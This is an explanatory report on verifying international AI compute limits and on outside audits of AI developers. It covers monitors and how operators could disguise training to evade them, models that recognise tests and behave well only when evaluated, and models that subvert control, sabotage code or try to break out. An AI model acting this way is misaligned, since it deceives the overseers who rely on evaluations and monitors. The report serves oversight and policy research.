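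Promises can also delay a law, because companies and officials can cite them as evidence that one is unnecessary. Members of the incoming Congress want stricter rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. A law that made the accord's four layers compulsory might have a better chance than most, since the President and six of the largest AI companies have already endorsed them.

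## Can limits on AI development be checked between rivals?

The EU and California both impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and both rely on developers to report how much they used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Within one country this may not matter much, because a company that lies to its regulator can end up in court. IFP thinks the threat of legal action alone might be enough to enforce domestic limits today. Governments can't use that threat against a rival state, so an agreement between the United States and China would need evidence that each side can check for itself.

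Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They give inspectors three tasks: follow new chips into monitored facilities, find existing chips that a party has not declared, and make sure that the chips in monitored facilities do only permitted work. All three have to succeed, because even a perfect meter in a declared data centre cannot detect a forbidden training run somewhere else.

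### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make a frontier AI chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. Inspectors at these companies' plants could register each chip as it is made, follow it through testing, packaging and shipping, and confirm that it arrives in a monitored facility. Members of the agreement would normally refuse to transfer chips to anyone outside it, and would stop production at any factory whose output inspectors could not follow.

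Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work with today's supply chain. If it failed, members could halt production altogether, because so few factories would have to close. Secret factories are not yet a realistic worry, since a plant that makes frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed. Thefts in transit are more plausible, and they matter more if a violation needs only a few hundred chips.

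American export controls show how much can get past a weaker system. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in the computing power each can use. It attributes the difference to sales that Washington approved, smuggling, chips made for front companies in third countries, and rented cloud computing. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Approved sales and cloud rental were legal, so they are little evidence of whether tracking works. Smuggling is a failure of tracking, and IFP wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require AI chips to support checks on their location.

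### Finding hidden capacity

Tracking does not cover chips that left the factory before an agreement began. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of them, or about 3 million. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but knowing which company owns a chip is not enough to locate it. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners.

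Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 clusters of 10,000. A determined search could find more than Epoch's 15%, because Epoch used public sources and looked only for the largest sites.

Physical searches for data centres rely on the heat they give off and the electricity they use. A cluster of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of size) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The cluster fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, where that equipment looks out of place. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This detection threshold rests on a single open study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

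Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on how many chips a violation takes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days of uninterrupted running. The table shows how much computation clusters of other sizes could do in the same time.

| H100 chips | Power | Training compute in 290 days | What a search could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
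| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability to a tenth, a developer can reach it in the same 290 days with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. The site then needs 1 megawatt instead of 10, and satellites can no longer identify it reliably. Inspectors also have far more places to check. A 2023 estimate counted between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The number above 1 megawatt falls between these ranges, and the figures exclude hospitals, factories and offices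 that look similar from above.

More efficient chips have the same effect because they fit the same computing power into a smaller building. Training methods that need less communication between chips could also allow a run to be split across several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, of the three tasks, the search for hidden capacity will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

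Proposed agreements differ widely in how small a site this search would have to find. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit that a hidden 10-megawatt site would need almost eight years to reach. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites cannot find 16 chips, so the draft depends on honest initial declarations, good purchase records, and informants.

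Deliberate concealment makes sites of any size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Sales records, building permits, interviews and whistleblowers can help find sites that satellites miss. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods notes that whistleblower programmes have exposed misconduct in other sensitive industries. But these sources may help less with small sites, which employ few people and produce few documents. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material that could be used in a bomb.

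If chip tracking worked, no more chips could reach hidden sites, so new purchases would at least not make the search harder. Members would then mainly have to account for the chips that already existed when they signed.

### Power and network meters

Inspectors at a declared site know where the chips are but must establish what the chips are doing. Many proposed agreements would limit training but allow inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training and inference draw power differently. In training, a chip processes a batch of data, calculates how the model should change and then updates the model's internal numbers. In inference, it only processes the request.

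For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished AI training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The step that updates the model's weights was the easiest part of AI training to recognise.

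Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the most difficult one only 48–88% of the time, but an additional test for the update step raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so they would hinder a cheater even if they worked.

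A state could invent a disguise that inspectors had never thought of, so the monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) works without examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, inspectors record the current that this work draws, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

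That false-alarm rate is very low for one chip, but 10,000 monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands at once, but Kimpson tested only a single chip running a small model. The monitor can also miss training, without any sign of a problem, if the recording of permitted work is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adapts.

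Sensors on individual chips give inspectors a lot of detail but require access to every server. A meter on the building's power supply is much easier to install and protect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a regular pattern that such a meter could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second, which doesn't happen with inference.

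In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. If the same were true of frontier models, a 290-day run would take between 560 and 1,060 days on the same chips.

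The figures are promising for such a cheap instrument, but all the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. The obvious next step is a trial at a real site with thousands of chips.

Inspectors can combine power readings with measurements of network traffic, which is heavy when chips train a model together. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from both kinds of signal. The software was tested on cooperative users, and its accuracy falls when a training run is split among several cloud providers.

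### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Meters can show what kind of work a chip is doing. Checking that an operator's account of the work is true takes more evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to get it by recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their scheme, together with the later check it is meant to support, has four steps:

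1. A device on every cable between the chips and the outside world computes hashes of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator has changed anything, the hash no longer matches.
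4. The facility repeats the computation and tells the inspectors whether the result agrees, without showing them the data.

Rival states are unlikely to trust a processor supplied by the other side. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light, to give each side its own copy of what the other side's equipment sends. Both sides also contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them to carry a secret message.

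The device exists only as a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It also relies on guards and physical inspections to make sure that data has no other way out. The recording is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of forbidden work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it does not prevent the work itself. The design has a serious gap because a model's ordinary answers can contain hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

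Exact re-runs would close most of that gap, but they are hard to do because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds 1.00 and 0.004 first, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. An AI chip performs huge numbers of additions, and as *DiFR* (2025) explains, their order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. An inspector who gets a slightly different answer therefore can't tell whether the operator cheated.

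Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the operator records the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. With this information, Cankaya could reproduce the results of inference exactly without slowing the original computation. A program running on ordinary processors also reproduced the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors may not need to own the same hardware as the operator. A few models that used particular compression software remained unpredictable.

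Inspectors need to repeat only a small sample. If a fraction f of the operator's records is false, the chance that k random re-runs expose at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose that 1% of an operator's records are false, that inspectors pick 300 records at random to re-run, and that a re-run always exposes a false one. Each re-run then has a 99% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the operator. This holds whether the operator has a million records or a billion.

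If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 re-runs catch the operator 26% of the time. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 re-runs would raise this to 96%. They would take only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power behind one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models.

None of these probabilities applies to undeclared chips. A state with 100,000 chips could declare 99,000 and hide the other 1,000. If every record from the declared chips were true, inspectors could re-run them all and find nothing wrong, while the hidden chips performed 10²⁵ FLOP in 290 days.

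Training is also harder to re-run than inference, and Cankaya did not test it. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so repeated runs can differ slightly. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that these differences can accumulate until the two finished models behave differently. Developers can use software that fixes the order, and Cankaya reports that some frontier developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable. An agreement could require such software, or inspectors could re-run short stretches of training between saved copies of the model.

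### Secure features on chips

A chip could also record its own activity. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its designers added the counters to help engineers find faults, and the operator's software can access them. A more secure version would use a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor the AI chip's instructions and data. Another proposal would scatter thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each of which would let the chip work only until a licensed allowance ran out. Ansari reports that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

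These designs could verify a limit on FLOP directly, without estimating it from power readings, but they are among the least mature tools. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governance on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and found that those most needed for treaties were the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. If work began in December 2026, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily monitor.

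China and the United States would each have good reason to suspect a security processor designed in the other country. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single method of checking how a chip was designed and made gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Ansari recommends designing chips to reveal tampering, a more modest goal than making them impossible to tamper with. Nuclear inspectors already use seals that work this way. A determined state could break one, but inspectors would see the break at their next visit. Such chips would be easier to engineer, but they would help only if inspectors visited often enough to act before a forbidden training run finished.

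### AI inspectors

Human inspectors who read a company's code and research notes would learn its secrets. IFP describes an alternative in which a trusted AI system examines the material, gives the shortest useful answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. MIRI thinks sufficiently capable AI systems could classify workloads or test models this way without leaking sensitive data.

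An AI inspector could check things that no meter can, such as whether a company had trained a model on data about making viruses more dangerous, which is one of the uses IFP suggests for better verification. But both sides would have to trust the inspector's judgement. The operator may try to mislead it, each side will worry that the other has tampered with it, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. No prototype has yet produced results comparable to those for power meters, so AI inspectors are best seen as a possible addition to simpler tools.

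### Limits on research itself

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Power meters are little help in detecting such research, since an experiment may need only a few chips. The draft would monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more, which a single chip running at the rate assumed above could complete in 290 days.

Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on people. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include whistleblower protection and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Only two, both from MIRI, include monitoring where AI researchers work. Such monitoring might show that 50 leading scientists had joined an obscure institute, but it would show little about what they did there. It would also put many innocent people under surveillance.

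If a company replaced 1,000 researchers with a million AI agents, its research would leave a much larger physical trace, because the agents run on chips. But the agents' reasoning is inference, and its power use may look the same as that of a customer-service chatbot, so inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on. A recorder at the edge of the data centre would miss anything the agents exchanged inside it, although Cankaya and colleagues are also studying recorders for internal traffic. Even with a complete record, someone would have to decide which experiments counted as forbidden research and which as safety work.

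This is a particular problem for pacing, because the employees' letter and IFP's proposal are both about automated AI research, and today's best prototypes can only distinguish training from inference. Until AI inspectors or something similar can be trusted, rivals would have to use cruder substitutes, such as a cap on the total compute a company may keep for internal use.

### What rivals could agree to now

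A complete shutdown is the easiest limit to check at a declared site, because inspectors can cut the power and confirm that it stays off. Partial limits are harder to check because inspectors must work out what the running chips are doing. IFP says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need mass inspections or closed data centres, and it worries that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Better verification would therefore help people who want to keep most AI development going at least as much as those who want to stop it.

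Forecasts of how soon verification could be ready vary widely, partly because they cover different tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that some agreements could rely on existing hardware. Meters and traffic recorders fit that timetable because engineers can add them to existing buildings, but secure chips would take longer on Ansari's figures. Neither forecast gives much reassurance about hidden data centres, which are hard to find because small sites look ordinary.

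Most researchers would combine several methods. Amodo recommends adding technical checks to intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits, and limiting what inspectors learn to a short list of agreed claims. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 87.5% of the time. But methods often fail together, for much the same reason. A small hidden site, for example, is hard to find by satellite, by its electricity use and through its employees, so the chance of exposing it could be far lower than 87.5%.

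Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, re-runs and cryptographic evidence under proof, and meters and secure chips under infrastructure. The paper also examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims.

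Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Their work is far from an official negotiating position. But it matters that American and Chinese researchers are considering the same methods, because Beijing would be unlikely to accept a system designed entirely by Americans.

### A trial in which people try to cheat

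Nearly all the results so far come from small experiments in which the same researchers built the detector and chose the disguises used to test it. IFP proposes a much tougher test. Under its proposal, CAISI and industry would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium that would set goals, fund engineers and arrange access to hardware. Access is an obstacle because a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

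The consortium would then hold a contest among companies, national AI institutes and other teams. Each team would get a real cluster, probably smaller than 1 megawatt, for training or inference. The teams would sign mock agreements about what their clusters may do and install verification equipment on one another's machines if both sides consented. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. After each round, the engineers could repair the weaknesses the cheaters had found.

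Such a contest would measure the chance of detecting a violation by someone trying hard to hide it, a figure the deterrence condition requires. It should also measure false alarms, the cost of the equipment and how much secret information leaks to the other side. A system that detects 95% of violations would be of little use if it flagged honest operators every week or revealed the design of their models.

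Testing whether anyone would find a secret cluster requires a separate exercise from a contest on known ones. Intelligence analysts would search for sites whose size and location only the organisers know. Repeating the exercise with sites of 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts would give a measured detection rate for each size, replacing the present estimate, which rests on one study.

The last step in IFP's plan is a pilot data centre where all the equipment has to work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. Intelligence specialists would attack it the way a rival state would. Such public investment has a precedent in Project Vela, through which the American government developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear explosions before and after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The AI pilot would be decisive if skilled attackers, with full control of the operator's software and months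 to prepare, still could not complete a forbidden training run before the inspectors noticed.

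## What can an outside auditor establish about a developer?

A power meter can show that a data centre is training a model, but it takes an audit to check whether the model is safe and whether its developer ran the safety tests it promised. An audit is an examination of a developer's models, records or conduct by someone outside the developer. Audits are quickly becoming normal. The six companies in the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, and in the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

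Suppose a developer announces that it ran every test in its safety framework, that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and that the model will not try to break out of the company's systems. The first claim is about the company's procedures, the second is about the model's abilities, and the third is about the model's future behaviour. An auditor who has confirmed one may still know almost nothing about the others.

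### The access each claim needs

To check a developer's procedures, an auditor needs access to its records and staff. Test logs and release approvals can show whether somebody ran a test in March or read the result, which the auditor cannot learn by questioning the model. The auditor can also compare these records with other evidence. For example, a log of 50 long tests should match the computing time the company used. Staff can explain gaps in the files and mention problems that nobody wrote down.

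An auditor can show that a model has a dangerous ability by querying it, because one success is enough. Showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, because the model may have failed due to its safeguards, poor prompting by the auditor, or performing below its ability. The auditor therefore needs a version without safeguards, time to find the methods that get the best results, and ideally permission to train the model further, since someone who stole a copy could do the same.

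An auditor needs the most access to assess behaviour. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on company practices, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An auditor needs saved copies of the model from different stages of training and transcripts of what it did when employees used it.

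| Access | What an auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | Whether users can get dangerous help | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Unreleased models, including versions without safeguards | Abilities before release | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Raw reasoning, model internals and training data | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the model suspected a test | How the company uses and monitors the model |
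| Records and staff | Whether the company followed its procedures, and how models behaved in internal use | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

### What clean tests can prove

A claim about future behaviour covers situations that have not happened yet, so an auditor can only sample them. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses. If the auditor's tests are independent and resemble real use, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, to a close approximation,

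p < 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to a million failures a day. This might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are attempts to break into other companies' servers. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

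Even this result assumes better tests than most auditors have. If the 3,000 tests are variations on 30 scenarios, they may provide little more information than 30 tests, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate near 10%. The tests may also leave out dangerous situations. A model could behave perfectly in short exercises but misuse a password that it finds during a long task. If that opportunity arises once in 100,000 uses, it will arise 10,000 times a day at a billion daily uses, and the auditor may never have tested it.

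Models may also recognise tests. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300, which the auditor usually can't identify, show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The limit therefore rises from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100.

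One way around this is to search transcripts of real use from inside the company instead of running tests. Another is to read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, for signs that it suspects a test or is planning something. Both methods need access that ordinary customers don't have, and the second may be getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

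### What METR found in Anthropic's records

The best evidence on what access adds to an audit comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw non-public material and found serious weaknesses in the argument. Anthropic had relied on a small internal survey about use of the model and, in summarizing the results, had counted one missing response as a "no".

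METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor can therefore find that a company's safety case is poor without finding that the model is dangerous, and a pass-or-fail result would hide that difference.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a later and longer inquiry placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, which let them make an estimate they could not have made by questioning a model. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as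 it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The records also differed from what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

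This mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for such a speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

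The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might speed up its rivals. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

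Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned against relying on such trust. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence. Other developers could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge how well the evaluators had done their job. Heavy redaction makes all of this harder. A possible compromise is to protect details of training methods, since these could help competitors move faster, but allow much less secrecy about monitoring and safeguards.

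### The arrangements of late 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

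| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments with employee-like access | A separate, limited assignment for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Delay | METR's November report appeared a week after its work ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
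| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but some subjects are off limits |

Anthropic's promise not to veto reports is a real change. Under the older terms that applied when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, Anthropic could have blocked publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company is most likely to use a veto when an audit goes badly, so Anthropic's restraint over a favourable or minor review is weak evidence of how it would respond to a damaging one. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

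OpenAI's assessors have the following assignments:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
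- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's assignment is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work. The assignment may well make the models safer, but it does little to help outsiders judge the company.

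The most worrying restriction is in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the agreement forbids publishing any results about such models, which the public has the least chance to judge for itself. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

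OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but finds that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

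A limited assignment can give an auditor more specific claims to assess. One of the claims Apollo Research will assess is "Training did not incentivize subversion", which is far more specific than a general assurance that a model is safe, and so closer to the testable claims that Cotra finds missing. But an auditor with a fixed list of claims may never look at the part of the company where something is going wrong.

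In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that even the broader arrangement at Anthropic is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR had disclosed the social ties. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold. That finding suggests that the ties have not made METR simply repeat the company's views. The objection about access still stands, because for now a developer can shut out an auditor it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would change this for the largest developers by making it an offence to refuse a verification organisation access.

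### Whether staff can speak to evaluators

Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to answer honestly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they do. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. The three posted a letter about their case on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day.

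OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that it concerned safety or speaking out. The company gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.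 In their letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to be frank with an evaluator may also disclose more than company policy allows. Either way, other employees may become less sure what they can safely tell an evaluator, and so tend to say less. California's law offers them little reassurance, because its whistleblower protections do not cover conversations with a private auditor.

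OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research sets clearer rules but gives OpenAI a lot of control. Apollo's staff may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval therefore couldn't tell Apollo that a manager had hidden a failed test unless OpenAI knew about the conversation first. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing one person's mistake as fact, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

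Evaluators could make the problem easier to judge by publishing how many interviews they requested, how many the company refused, and how often a company representative was present. Transluce has promised something similar for its requests for access to models and documents. An anonymous channel to the auditor would also help, if the auditor could follow up a tip without revealing who sent it.

### Audits with planted faults

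METR's reviews show that auditors can find problems, but not how many they miss. One way to measure this is to plant faults and count how many the auditors find. Researchers have run small exercises of this kind with models trained to hide a goal. A full trial would also cover the company's records and staff.

Suppose an independent body gives auditors 40 cases, 20 of which contain a fault, without telling them which are faulty. A fault might be a model that sabotages computer code under rare conditions, a log from which someone has deleted the failed tests, or a group of AI agents left out of the monitoring system. If the auditors find 14 of the 20 faults, they have detected 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they also report faults in five of the 20 sound cases, a quarter of honest developers could expect a false accusation.

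The trial could also measure how much each kind of access helps auditors find faults. One group would only query the models, a second would also see their internals and training data, and a third would also have access to company records and staff. If the first group found three faults and the third found 14, developers would find it hard to justify offering only query access. If all the groups found about the same number, there would be much less reason to let outsiders read a company's internal messages.

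Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, because a dangerous tendency that emerges in training may take a form nobody expected. Organisers could therefore also test auditors on real incidents, giving them the records from the weeks before and asking them to identify the danger. Famous cases such as the Hugging Face break-in would be useless because every auditor knows what happened. If California's allegations are correct, OpenAI has more than 50 undisclosed incidents that would be much better material.

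OpenAI and METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, the systems meant to catch misbehaving models, and have provisionally agreed on another assessment. Testing auditors in a similar way would require a developer willing to plant faults in its own systems and hide them from most of its staff, since an employee who knew about the faults could easily reveal them in an interview.

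## Can standards be written for abilities that are hard to measure?

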